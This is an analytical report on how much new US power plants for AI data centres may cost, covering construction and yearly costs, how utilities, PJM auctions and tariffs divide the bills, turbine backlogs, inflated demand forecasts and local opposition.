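The US$110 billion is a large sum for the power industry but small compared with the spending plans of the companies that want the electricity. Amazon plans to spend about US$220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to US$205 billion, Microsoft about US$170 billion and Meta up to US$145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is up to US$740 billion, and at that rate less than eight weeks of spending would cover all 45 GW. Spread over five years, the plants would cost US$22 billion a year, or about 3% of that total.

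That spending covers more than data centres, including Amazon's warehouses, and some of it is outside the United States. In January 2026, Moody's gave a narrower figure, expecting six American companies to invest US$500 billion in data centres that year, according to Insurance Journal. The plants would cost 22% of that amount, and less than 4% of Moody's five-year worldwide total of at least US$3 trillion.

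A developer would pay so much to get power early because a power plant costs far less than the data centre it supplies. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to cost US$3.9 trillion by 2030. If the United States accounts for a little under half of that and adds 48 GW of data centres, each gigawatt will cost very roughly US$37 billion. An on-site gas plant with 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines would cost US$3.2 billion to US$4.1 billion at the Moody's average price, or about a tenth as much.

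Most of the US$37 billion pays for equipment that ages quickly. The consulting firm McKinsey expects companies to spend US$6.7 trillion on AI and cloud computing from 2025 through 2030, including US$4.4 trillion on computers and related equipment, according to The Information. At that ratio, this equipment accounts for about US$24 billion of the US$37 billion. If it stays competitive for five years, a year without power wastes about US$5 billion of its value, more than the whole gas plant costs.

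A developer could therefore pay double for 1.5 GW of turbines, an extra US$3.7 billion, and still be better off if the power arrived nine months sooner. This assumes customers are waiting and the computers are already on site. A developer who delays buying the computers loses less while waiting for power, but still gives up the income. BloombergNEF's November report refers to the "huge financial rewards" of getting power quickly, and Samuel Scroggins of Lazard says that "value is shifting to whoever can deliver capacity the fastest".

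An AI company may be willing to pay for a power plant but unable to. Executives at large energy companies told The Information that they were avoiding AI customers without excellent credit when negotiating expensive projects. Amazon or Microsoft can pay for a plant with money from its own business, while a younger AI company may have to convince lenders that its customers will still be there in ten years.

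Utilities have to buy turbines in the same market as technology companies, without the same reward for speed. At US$2,290 per kilowatt, Duke's turbine would have cost less than the Moody's average, and a technology company might well have thought it cheap. But North Carolina's regulators had to consider households and other customers, and Duke had not shown how much the turbine would serve data centres.

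## What the plants add to yearly electricity costs, and who pays

Moody's estimates that the plants could add US$25 billion to US$30 billion a year to American electricity costs. Standard assumptions about financing, fuel and upkeep account for US$18 billion to US$21 billion of that. The rest probably comes from how quickly owners expect to get their money back.

### From a construction cost to a yearly cost

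The owner of a power plant borrows part of the money, raises the rest from shareholders, and repays both over the years the plant runs. If the payments are equal each year, as on a mortgage, they come to:

A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A is the yearly payment, P is the construction cost, r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require, and n is the number of years. At 8% over 30 years, the yearly payment on US$110 billion is about US$9.8 billion. At 10% over 20 years, it is about US$12.9 billion.

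The gas plants would also need about US$6 billion of fuel a year, based on the 4 billion cubic feet a day in the Moody's estimate and a price of US$4 per million Btu. Each US$1 increase in that price would add US$1.5 billion a year. Staff, repairs, insurance and uranium for the reactors might add US$2 billion a year, or about US$44 per kilowatt of capacity. This reconstruction assumes both the gas price and the upkeep figure.

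| Return to investors | Years of payments | Yearly payment on US$110 billion | With fuel and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30 | US$9.8 billion | US$18 billion |
| 8% | 20 | US$11.2 billion | US$19 billion |
| 10% | 30 | US$11.7 billion | US$20 billion |
| 10% | 20 | US$12.9 billion | US$21 billion |
| 10% | 10 | US$17.9 billion | US$26 billion |

Lazard's prices give a similar figure. The reconstructed mix of plants would produce about 227 TWh a year, which would cost about US$20 billion at Lazard's 2026 average of US$90 per megawatt-hour for combined-cycle gas.

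That leaves between US$4 billion and US$12 billion of the Moody's figure unexplained. Power lines probably don't explain the gap, because The Straits Times attributes the yearly cost to the new power plants alone. Only the last row of the table, which assumes the cost of a gas plant is recovered in ten years, reaches the reported range, and few utilities recover it that quickly.

More likely, Moody's looked at the early years, when a regulated utility charges the most for a new plant. The utility writes off the same share of the plant's cost each year and earns a return on the balance. Suppose it borrows half the money at 5.5%, raises the other half from shareholders who are allowed a 10% return, and pays 25% tax on the shareholders' profit. It then has to collect 9.4% a year on that balance, in addition to the write-off. For the US$77 billion of plants that are not on data centre sites,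 written off over 30 years, customers would pay US$9.8 billion in the first year and US$6.2 billion in the sixteenth. Equal payments at 8% would be US$6.8 billion a year.

Higher gas prices could also explain part of the gap. Existing American power plants burn roughly 35 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so if the extra demand raised the price by 25 cents per million Btu, their fuel would cost about US$3.3 billion more a year. It is unknown whether Moody's counted this effect.

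### Why data centres' direct payments look so large

Data centres will directly pay at most US$15 billion of the yearly cost, according to Wobbrock. That is 50% to 60% of the total, although on-site plants make up only about 30% of the build-out. A 30% share of the yearly cost would be US$7.5 billion to US$9 billion.

The best explanation is that developers have to recover the cost of their plants much faster than utilities do. Many plan to run the plants only until a grid connection is available, and a lender may not want to rely on a single AI customer for 30 years. To test this, the next table splits the US$110 billion into US$33 billion for on-site plants and US$77 billion for the others. It allocates a little over half of the gas to the on-site plants because simple-cycle turbines burn more per kilowatt-hour.

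| Assumptions | On-site plants | Other plants | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments for all plants over 30 years at 8% | US$6.6 billion | US$11.2 billion | US$17.8 billion |
| On-site plants paid off in 7 years at 10%; utilities' first-year charge for the rest | US$10.5 billion | US$14.2 billion | US$24.7 billion |
| On-site plants paid off in 5 years at 12%, with gas at US$6 per million Btu; utilities' first-year charge for the rest | US$14.4 billion | US$14.2 billion | US$28.6 billion |

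The last row comes close to both reported figures. Its assumptions are aggressive but not absurd. Five years is about as long as the computers in the building stay competitive, and US$6 gas is believable because owners often pay for pipeline space through the price of their fuel. The match shows that the two figures can be reconciled, but it is weak evidence that Moody's reconciled them this way, because a match is easy to find with so many assumptions to adjust.

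Other explanations are possible:

- The US$15 billion is a ceiling ("as much as"), and the expected amount may be much lower.
- If the 30% is a share of capacity, the on-site plants' share of the money could be higher, because some developers are buying fuel cells at several times the price of a turbine.
- Wobbrock may have included what data centres pay for plants elsewhere under long contracts, and the distinction may have been lost between his e-mail and the article.

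If fast repayment is the explanation, the yearly cost will fall below US$25 billion to US$30 billion once developers have paid off their plants. The on-site part in the last row would drop from US$14.4 billion to about US$5 billion for fuel and upkeep.

### An average household's share

If data centres pay US$15 billion a year directly, grid customers must cover the remaining US$10 billion to US$15 billion. Spread evenly over the country's forecast use of about 4,260 TWh in 2030, this adds 0.23 to 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay US$25 to US$37 more, or US$2 to US$3 a month, which is up to about 2% of a typical yearly bill of around US$1,800. If data centres paid nothing directly and all customers shared the full US$25 billion to US$30 billion, the household would pay US$62 to US$74 more a year.

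No regulator spreads costs this way. A family in Oregon doesn't pay for a gas plant in Georgia, and a family in Virginia may pay several times the average. Wobbrock told Bloomberg that the effect on consumers depends on rate-making and other rules for dividing costs in each area.

### How a regulated utility recovers the cost

In much of the country, one company owns the power plants and the wires and sells electricity to everyone in its territory. To charge customers for a new plant, it files a rate case with the state regulator. The regulator first works out how much the utility may collect in a year:

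revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × value not yet written off)

The regulator can leave out spending it considers imprudent. It then divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories, usually according to how much electricity each class uses overall and at the busiest times. Finally, it sets each class's prices.

The division of costs among customer classes can shift costs to households even when a data centre pays the same rate as everybody else. For example, suppose a utility's customers draw 9 GW at the peak. Its old plants, which are largely paid off, cost US$150 a year per kilowatt of that peak, or US$1.35 billion. A data centre adds 1 GW, and the utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for US$2.5 billion, which adds about US$320 million to costs in its first year. The new total of US$1.67 billion, divided over 10 GW, is US$167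 per kilowatt. The data centre therefore pays US$167 million, and the existing customers pay US$153 million more than before, which is almost half the first-year cost of a plant they didn't need.

The important decisions come early, when regulators approve new plants. By the time a rate case divides the bill, the utility has usually spent the money, and a regulator that approved the plant would find it hard to call the spending imprudent. Georgia Power, for example, updated its long-term plan ahead of schedule because its demand forecasts had jumped. Microsoft, which owns data centres itself, testified that the forecasts could lead the utility to buy too much generation, including too much from carbon-intensive sources. State regulators approved the update in April 2024 under a settlement. According to S&P Global, it called for more than 1.4 GW of gas- and oil-fired plants by 2027, at an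 expected cost to customers of about US$3 billion.

### How PJM's capacity auctions reach bills

In PJM's region, most power plants belong to companies that compete to sell electricity, and many utilities own only the wires. PJM holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. All successful sellers in an area receive the same price, so when data centres push up demand, existing plants also earn more, even a 40-year-old coal plant. Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, who model the American power system, noted in 2025 that one auction had raised the price from US$30 to US$270 per megawatt-day. That is an increase from about US$11 to US$99 a year for each kilowatt of capacity.

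The July 2026 *Market Monitor Report* from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centres US$6.3 billion of the US$16.4 billion that capacity will cost in the year from June 2028. Over the last four auctions, their share was US$29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. That would build 12 GW of new plants at the Moody's average price, but most of it goes to existing plants.

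Much of this money pays for demand that hasn't appeared yet. PJM's forecast for the latest auction included 21.5 GW of data centres, of which 16.4 GW was on top of the data centre demand already in its ordinary load figures. In the previous auction, in December 2025, about US$6.2 billion of the US$6.5 billion attributed to data centres came from unbuilt sites, according to Utility Dive.

From January to July 2026, capacity costs from data centres added US$10.48 to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour in PJM, or 9% of the price, according to Utility Dive (2026). If all of this cost were passed on evenly to customers, a household using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about US$110 more, at least three times its share of the Moody's remainder. The monitor's figure leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself or on the cost of power lines.

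Data centres account for only part of the rise in PJM's prices. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power cost US$38 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier, with US$23 of the increase coming from higher prices for electricity itself and US$13 from capacity. Much of the increase came from an extreme January, when electricity alone averaged US$155 per megawatt-hour. How much of any increase reaches a household, and when, depends on its utility and the state commission (Egan, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*).

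The auction figures include the extra money that customers pay to existing plants when supply is short, which the Moody's estimate probably omits. A calculation based on the cost of new plants covers only what their owners need to recover. In PJM alone, data centres' US$6.3 billion equals 42% to 63% of the US$10 billion to US$15 billion that Moody's leaves for grid customers nationwide.

The capacity payment of US$99 a year covers less than half of what a new plant costs to finance at the Moody's average price, even on the cheapest terms in the first table. The owner has to earn the rest by selling electricity, and the auction guarantees the payment for only one year. High prices are supposed to encourage companies to build, which would bring prices down again, but the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that one-year prices are not enough to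 attract the investment. Longer commitments might attract it, but the state warns that they would put more risk on existing customers.

### What a large-load tariff requires

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for very big customers. Regulators use them to make sure a data centre pays for what a utility builds on its behalf. One of the best known is in Ohio, where the state regulator approved terms for new data centres served by AEP Ohio in July 2025. They apply to sites larger than 25 megawatts:

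- The data centre pays each month for at least 85% of the power it signed up for, even if it uses less.
- The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the site builds up to full use.
- The developer has to show that it can afford the commitment.
- A developer that cancels the project or can't meet its obligations pays an exit fee.

A data centre that reserves 500 megawatts and uses only 300 therefore pays for 425 megawatts. This discourages developers from reserving far more than they need, or from making the same request to several utilities and keeping whichever connection comes first. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in October 2025 that the tariff was "culling duplicative or speculative requests", according to S&P Global.

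AEP Ohio owns wires but no power plants, so the tariff's minimum payments protect its other customers only from the cost of unused lines and substations. Those customers are still exposed to higher prices in PJM's auctions, because AEP Ohio's territory is in PJM.

Where a utility owns its plants, a tariff can cover them too. The protection matters more there because stranded costs would probably fall on other customers, as London Economics International warned in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental law group. A 12-year contract would help only in part, because a utility that writes off a gas plant over 30 years would still have 60% of the cost to recover when the contract ended.

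A minimum payment would not be enough to protect the existing customers of the made-up utility above. Even if the data centre used all the power it reserved and stayed for decades, they would still pay US$153 million in the first year, because the regulator averaged the cost of the new plant with that of the old ones. To avoid this, the regulator would have to put data centres in a separate class and charge that class for the new plants. Tariffs are spreading, but Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that public opposition, changing state policies and how utilities make profits are complicating the effort. A utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to want the data centre even on terms that are bad for its other customers.

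### Federal and state rules as of December 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets and power lines that carry electricity between states, while state regulators oversee household bills. Both usually have to act to make a data centre pay its full cost, and neither had finished doing so by December 2026.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM but not the Texas operator, to justify or change their rules for large customers. It told them to address five subjects, including how to prevent costs from shifting to other customers. FERC suggested that the rules cover new commercial or industrial sites with a peak of at least 50 megawatts. According to the law firm White & Case, owners of power lines would have to sign agreements with each large customer under which the customer pays a minimum amount toward the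 owners' costs, backed by financial guarantees.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM left out who should pay for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The objection is serious because a new data centre may need a stronger line a hundred miles away that many customers use, and a charge for the connection alone would not cover that line.

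The grid operators replied in November. PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

PJM is also trying to buy extra capacity and charge it to the customers who need it. Its latest auction left it about 6.8 GW short of its target, and in the summer it proposed a one-time purchase to fill the gap. FERC approved only part of the plan in September, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM revised the cost division and filed again on 29 October, hoping to start buying on 1 March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Analysts at Jefferies think the purchase could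 be as small as 0.63 GW because utilities have lowered their forecasts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

Even a well-designed purchase would protect households only if the states cooperated. PJM charges the companies that supply electricity to customers, and a state regulator decides how a utility divides those charges among its customers. When PJM first filed the plan, it acknowledged that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

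The split in authority also limits what PJM can do on its own. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation, which would have given them a strong reason to pay for plants. FERC rejected most of that proposal in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

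The market monitor wants to go further and take data centres out of the capacity market. Their operators would buy capacity in a separate auction, so a shortage that data centres caused would raise only the price their operators pay. This proposal deals with the US$6.3 billion more directly than the others for PJM. It would also require PJM to decide which plants are available to each auction, and data centre operators would object to paying more than other customers for the same service.

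The Trump administration supports the principle that data centres should pay. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to charge large new users for the generation and infrastructure they need. Under the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as the consultancy Stout describes it, technology companies should build, bring or buy their own power and pay its full cost. The pledge's effect depends on the tariffs and contracts that implement it, and the parties disagree about what "full cost" means. It could mean the price of a connection, the price of a new plant, or the price of a new plant plus the effect on everyone else's capacity bill.

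### Whether data centres raise everyone's prices

The most detailed recent projection comes from Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University and colleagues. They modelled the cheapest way to meet demand, hour by hour, in 26 regions covering the lower 48 states, with and without growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining. By 2030 that growth would raise electricity costs by a national average of 6% to 29%, depending on the scenario, and by up to 57% in the worst-affected region, according to NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026). The steepest rises would be in places such as Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and west Texas.

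Despite the title, these are wholesale prices, not bills. The model calculates what it would cost to supply one more unit of electricity in each place. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill and the utility passes on the full increase, a 6% to 29% rise in wholesale prices would add 3% to 15% to the bill. Regulated utilities that own their plants charge for what those plants cost to run and finance, so a jump in wholesale prices would affect their customers less than customers in PJM.

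At an illustrative wholesale price of US$50 per megawatt-hour, the 4,260 TWh the country would use in 2030 would cost US$213 billion. Between 6% and 29% of that is US$13 billion to US$62 billion, a range that includes the Moody's figure. The upper end is higher than anything Moody's suggests, probably because a higher price in the model applies to electricity from old plants as well as new ones.

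The results vary partly because they are very sensitive to the price of gas, and partly because forecasts of demand differ. In 2025, largely the same researchers expected data centres and crypto mining to raise average generation costs by 8%. Johnson and his colleagues also found that spreading data centres around the country would lower the regional peaks but barely change the national average, while restoring federal incentives for renewable power would reduce the increase.

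The IEA argues that data centres don't have to raise electricity prices. Plants and power lines cost nearly the same whether or not customers use them fully, so a large customer that draws power steadily can spread those costs over more electricity. This argument holds where a system has spare capacity. Where supply is tight, the IEA accepts that new demand can require new investment and raise prices, and data centres make this worse because they are built quickly and close together.

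Recent history provides evidence for the IEA's argument. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that average electricity prices, after inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. But the average can fall without households gaining anything. Large customers pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so adding many of them lowers the average even if nobody's rate changes. For most of that period, utilities could also serve new customers from plants they already had, and turbines were much cheaper than they are now.

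Suppose the made-up utility also spends US$1.8 billion a year on wires, offices and other things that don't grow when the data centre arrives. Spreading that over 10 GW instead of 9 cuts the existing customers' share by US$180 million. They were paying US$153 million more for power plants, so overall they save US$27 million. If the data centre also needs new lines that cost US$100 million a year, and the regulator spreads that over everyone, the existing customers pay US$63 million more overall. Whether they save money depends on whether the data centre pays more than it costs to serve, and a regulator can change that by changing who pays for the lines.

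Jeffrey Rissman and Eric Gimon of the think tank Energy Innovation argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* (2026) that on-site gas plants will raise costs for homes and businesses, even though the developer pays the full cost of the plants. A data centre that stays off the grid contributes nothing to the fixed cost of the wires, so other customers don't get the saving they would have had if it had connected. Its turbines also compete for the gas that heats homes and fuels other power plants. The 4 billion cubic feet a day in the Moody's estimate is only about 4% of US gas production, so the effect on the price may be small, but it would reach people who live nowhere near a data centre.

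In PJM, price rises are more likely than savings up to 2030. Its auction prices have already risen, it is short of capacity, and new gas plants, which cost far more than old ones, will raise the average cost. Savings are most likely where a utility has spare plants, the data centre can cut its use in the few hours when the system is strained, and the tariff charges the data centre for any new equipment. In Rhodium Group's modelling, as in Johnson's, the cost of running the grid rises with data centre demand. Household rates may not rise, because more customers also share the cost, but states that keep their old rules for dividing costs risk raising other people's bills.

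## Whether the plants and the data centres will be built

Companies could finish most of the 45 GW by 2030 or soon after if they already have places in the queue for gas turbines. Demand looks safer than news of cancelled projects suggests, because developers would have to build only a small part of what they have announced to meet the IEA's forecast. But plants and data centres could still open in different states, or several years apart, and somebody would have to pay for any that stood idle.

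### What a gas plant needs before it can run

Getting the turbine now takes the longest. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Connecting to the grid can take as long. The other times in the table are typical ranges for American projects, and a single plant can fall well outside them.

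| What the plant needs | What takes the time | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine | Waiting for a place in the factory's schedule | 4.5 years or more for a new GE Vernova reservation |
| Site | Buying land and getting local zoning approval | 6 to 18 months |
| Permits | An air pollution permit and, for a utility, the state regulator's approval | 1 to 2 years |
| Gas supply | A short connecting pipe, or a new main pipeline | 1 to 2 years, or 3 to 5 |
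| Grid connection | Engineering studies, then new lines and transformers | nearly 5 years for projects finished in 2023 |
| Construction | Assembling a simple-cycle plant, or a combined-cycle one | 1 to 1.5 years, or 2.5 to 3 |

Most of these steps overlap, so a plant's opening date depends mostly on the slowest one. A utility that reserved a large GE Vernova turbine in December 2026 could get its permits and prepare the site while it waited. The turbine would arrive in 2031, and installing and testing it would take many months, so the plant would probably open in 2032. A combined-cycle plant needs its turbine on site by about mid-2029 to open by the end of 2030.

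Utility Dive also reports long waits for electrical gear such as transformers, and says a boom in factory building strained supplies of steel and switchgear in 2023. *Grid Access, Not Land, Emerges as Bottleneck for Data Center Construction*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that large transmission projects face lengthy environmental reviews and that regulators have become more willing to approve data centres that bring their own power. An on-site plant can skip the grid connection at first, but it still needs a turbine or engine, a permit, a gas pipe and a crew.

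Skilled workers are also scarce. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of labour and equipment among the threats to even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. Power plants and data centres need many of the same electricians, pipefitters and welders, so building one slows construction of the other.

According to The Straits Times, Moody's found that politicians and regulators were taking longer to review and structure electricity rates, which it called "a new source of potential delays" for data centres. Until rates are settled, developers have trouble borrowing because they don't know what their power will cost, and utilities are reluctant to order plants without knowing which customers will pay for them.

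AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023, and the regulator did not approve its tariff for them until July 2025, which delayed developers by more than two years. But the review also produced the minimum payments and exit fees that protect other customers, so a state that hurries its reviews to open data centres sooner may give up some of that protection.

### How far the turbine orders stretch

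Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Jaffe (2026), who writes for the energy training company EUCI, puts the mid-2026 order books at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. These total 220 GW, about seven times the gas capacity in the Moody's estimate, but the buyers are spread around the world.

The queue is still growing. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova (2026) shipped 3 GW of gas turbines and signed agreements for another 20 GW. At that rate of shipment, the 116 GW would take almost ten years to deliver. Delivering all of it by the end of 2031 would require about 21 GW a year, 1.75 times the second quarter's pace. The company has been expanding its factories, so this is possible, but the delivery dates depend on the expansion going well.

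ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language account of GE Vernova's third-quarter results, reports that the company had signed agreements for 52 GW since January and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. It had about 100 customers for gas equipment in 25 countries. A fifth of these customers were data centre operators, not counting utilities that buy turbines to serve data centres.

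Of the 116 GW in GE Vernova's queue in July, 53 GW were orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule until the customer orders. Some of those customers may never order. A developer whose data centre is not built would probably give up its slot or try to pass it on, which could let another buyer open a plant sooner than the 2031 date suggests.

Whether the 30 GW of gas plants in the Moody's estimate will be built therefore depends mostly on who reserved turbines in 2024, 2025 and early 2026. The steam turbine supplies about a third of a combined-cycle plant's output, so if the grid plants total 16.5 GW, as in the earlier reconstruction, they need about 11 GW of gas turbines. American utilities have very likely reserved that much capacity between them, though some of the plants will serve growing demand from other customers.

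Developers without a slot are turning to smaller turbines and other suppliers. GE Vernova's second-quarter orders included 61 turbines derived from jet engines and 52 large ones. ServerNews links to a report that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in turbine orders from the United States. Buying what is available gets plants running sooner, but it means more of them use less efficient turbines.

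### On-site plants that have broken ground

Satellite images show progress better than announcements do. The IEA used them to track on-site gas projects at American data centres and found that around one-fifth had started land clearing or construction by its April 2026 report. If those projects are of average size, about 11 GW of Cleanview's earlier count of 56 GW would be under way, or about 20 GW of the American part of BloombergNEF's March count. The Moody's estimate includes roughly 13.5 GW of on-site plants, which lies between the two.

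This supports the estimate only weakly, because clearing land is cheap and a developer can do it without owning any turbines. Hausfather found that only about 30% of the capacity planned for off-grid sites has identified equipment. About 2 GW was running in August 2026, so reaching 13.5 GW by the end of 2030 would require a little under 3 GW of new on-site plants a year. That is much faster than developers have managed so far, although most of them started only recently.

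The IEA doubts that on-site gas always saves time. Because on-site plants need so many spare turbines, a data centre that leaves the queue for the grid takes up extra places in the queue for turbines. The first developers to do this may still save time, but if they all did it at once, the turbine queue would grow and most of the time saved would disappear.

### What the country has been building

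American companies added roughly 50 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, the most since the early 2000s. The 45 GW in the Moody's estimate, spread over five years, is 9 GW a year, less than a fifth of that pace.

The comparison is less favourable for gas than for solar and batteries. Solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of those additions, and at the recent pace the industry could build the estimate's roughly 13 GW of them in about four months. Gas plants accounted for only a few gigawatts a year, while the estimate requires 6 GW a year for data centres alone. More is needed to supply factories and homes and to replace retiring coal plants.

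US builders added about 19 GW of gas plants in 2018, when turbines were easy to buy and data centres needed fewer electricians. A shortage of skilled workers probably won't stop the country from adding 6 GW a year once the turbines arrive, but a rush of late deliveries in 2029 and 2030 would be hard to handle.

A widely quoted comparison of growth rates overstates the gap between data centres' demand for power and the grid's supply. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that data centres' power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Because the grid is much bigger, 2% growth on about 4,000 TWh adds 80 TWh a year, while 19% growth on the IEA's figure of 224 TWh for data centres adds 43 TWh. On those figures, the country as a whole can keep up if other customers take no more than the remaining 37 TWh. Northern Virginia can't keep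 up, because so much of the growth is concentrated there.

### Why connection requests overstate demand

Utilities' lists of requests, taken together, count some data centres several times. Developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). For example, a developer that wants one 500 MW campus might apply to utilities in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The four utilities would together record 2 GW of new demand, although the campus would need only 500 MW. None of them could tell from its own records which site the developer prefers.

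Other requests come from speculators who have neither computers nor a tenant. They secure land and a place in the queue for power, hoping to sell both to a technology company. Where applications are cheap, they risk little money. AEP Ohio's requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after its new tariff made applicants commit money, so the applicants behind more than half of the original capacity were unwilling to pay for their place.

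The national totals are implausible for the same reason. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026), developers are still seeking power for roughly 600 GW of proposed data centres, which is about four-fifths of the country's record peak demand. Developers of another 183 GW have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. Even the signed projects are almost four times the 48 GW that the IEA expects the country to add between 2025 and 2030. Some of those agreements will take effect after 2030, and some developers will cancel.

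Data centres with scheduled opening dates can also be late. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of those due to open within four quarters did so on time. It now expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, and about 50% over two years. Its researchers say labour and supply chain shortages are the most common causes of delay.

Counts of building sites tell a similar story:

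- For 2026, up to 11 GW of the capacity planned worldwide showed no sign of construction in February, according to the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) notes that data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build.
- For 2027, the research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 GW in the United States. Some 20 GW of it had not begun land clearing by 4 August, according to Business Report, and the tracking firm SynMax expects only the low 20s of gigawatts to open.

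Even with delays like these, there would be plenty of data centres to use the power from the plants in the Moody's estimate. Goldman Sachs expects US data centre capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, with 13.6 GW added in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. The IEA doesn't expect capacity to reach 100 GW until 2030. If only 22 GW were added in 2027, in line with SynMax's forecast, capacity would still grow by about 36 GW over the two years, three-quarters of the growth the IEA expects over five years.

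Data centres may be built faster than the servers to fill them can be supplied. By the IEA's figures, the memory shortage would limit new AI servers in the United States to about 15 GW a year through 2027, including their cooling. Many data centres that open in 2027 would therefore take time to fill, and until then they would use less power than their official capacity. A utility that sizes a plant for a full data centre could have it ready several years before that power is needed.

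### Opposition, moratoriums and the midterm elections

Local opposition has grown quickly. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cites an Embold Research survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. Their main reason was the cost of energy. S&P Global reported at least 188 activist groups in 2025, with the largest clusters in the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states.

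Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks the projects these groups oppose. It counted 20 that were delayed or cancelled in the second quarter of 2025, worth about US$100 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it counted at least 75 that were blocked or delayed, worth about US$130 billion, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025.

A data centre with its computers costs US$37 billion per gigawatt, so US$130 billion pays for only about 3.5 GW. The capacity could be two or three times larger if many of the announced values leave out the computers. The total also includes projects that were delayed rather than cancelled, and a developer who loses a vote in one county can try the next. Opposition on this scale slows the boom and shifts projects elsewhere, but it hasn't yet removed enough capacity to undermine the IEA's forecast.

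In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on building the largest data centres. It should last a year, while the state studies their energy demand. Korolov reports that 127 other American jurisdictions have similar bans. New York also plans to make data centres pay more for their energy or supply their own, which could lead to more on-site gas plants.

Texas matters more because developers plan to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the Texas grid and temporarily halted approvals, according to *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* by Capstone, a policy research firm that advises investors. The grid operator's final report is due in mid-December 2026. Capstone saw the order mainly as a way to keep bad headlines out of an election campaign, and expected little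 risk for developers who answered the operator's questions. The audit could even help serious developers if it clears away speculative requests.

*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported the largest estimate of political risk. The energy analytics firm Orennia found that 191 GW of planned data centres, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risk after the November midterm elections. That is about four times the growth the IEA expects by 2030, so developers would have left most of it unbuilt by then regardless of the elections. Being at risk also does not mean that a project will be cancelled.

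The locations of the planned power plants are more worrying than the total. Goldman Sachs expects new data centres to tighten power supply only slightly in Texas and Georgia, because companies are planning so many plants there. If political opposition keeps data centres out of those two states, the plants will be built without many of their expected customers.

### Who pays when the customer doesn't come

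The cost of an idle plant falls on different people depending on who built it and what the data centre signed.

| Arrangement | Who loses first | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|
| A regulated utility builds the plant and recovers its cost through ordinary rates | The utility's other customers | Its shareholders, if the regulator refuses to let it recover the cost |
| A regulated utility builds it under a contract with minimum payments | The technology company or developer, until the contract ends | The other customers, then the shareholders |
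| An independent company builds it and sells the power to a data centre under a long contract | The data centre's owner, for as long as it can pay | The plant's shareholders, then its lenders |
| An independent company builds it with no contract and sells to the market | The plant's shareholders | Its lenders |
| A developer builds it on site for its own data centre | The developer | Its lenders |

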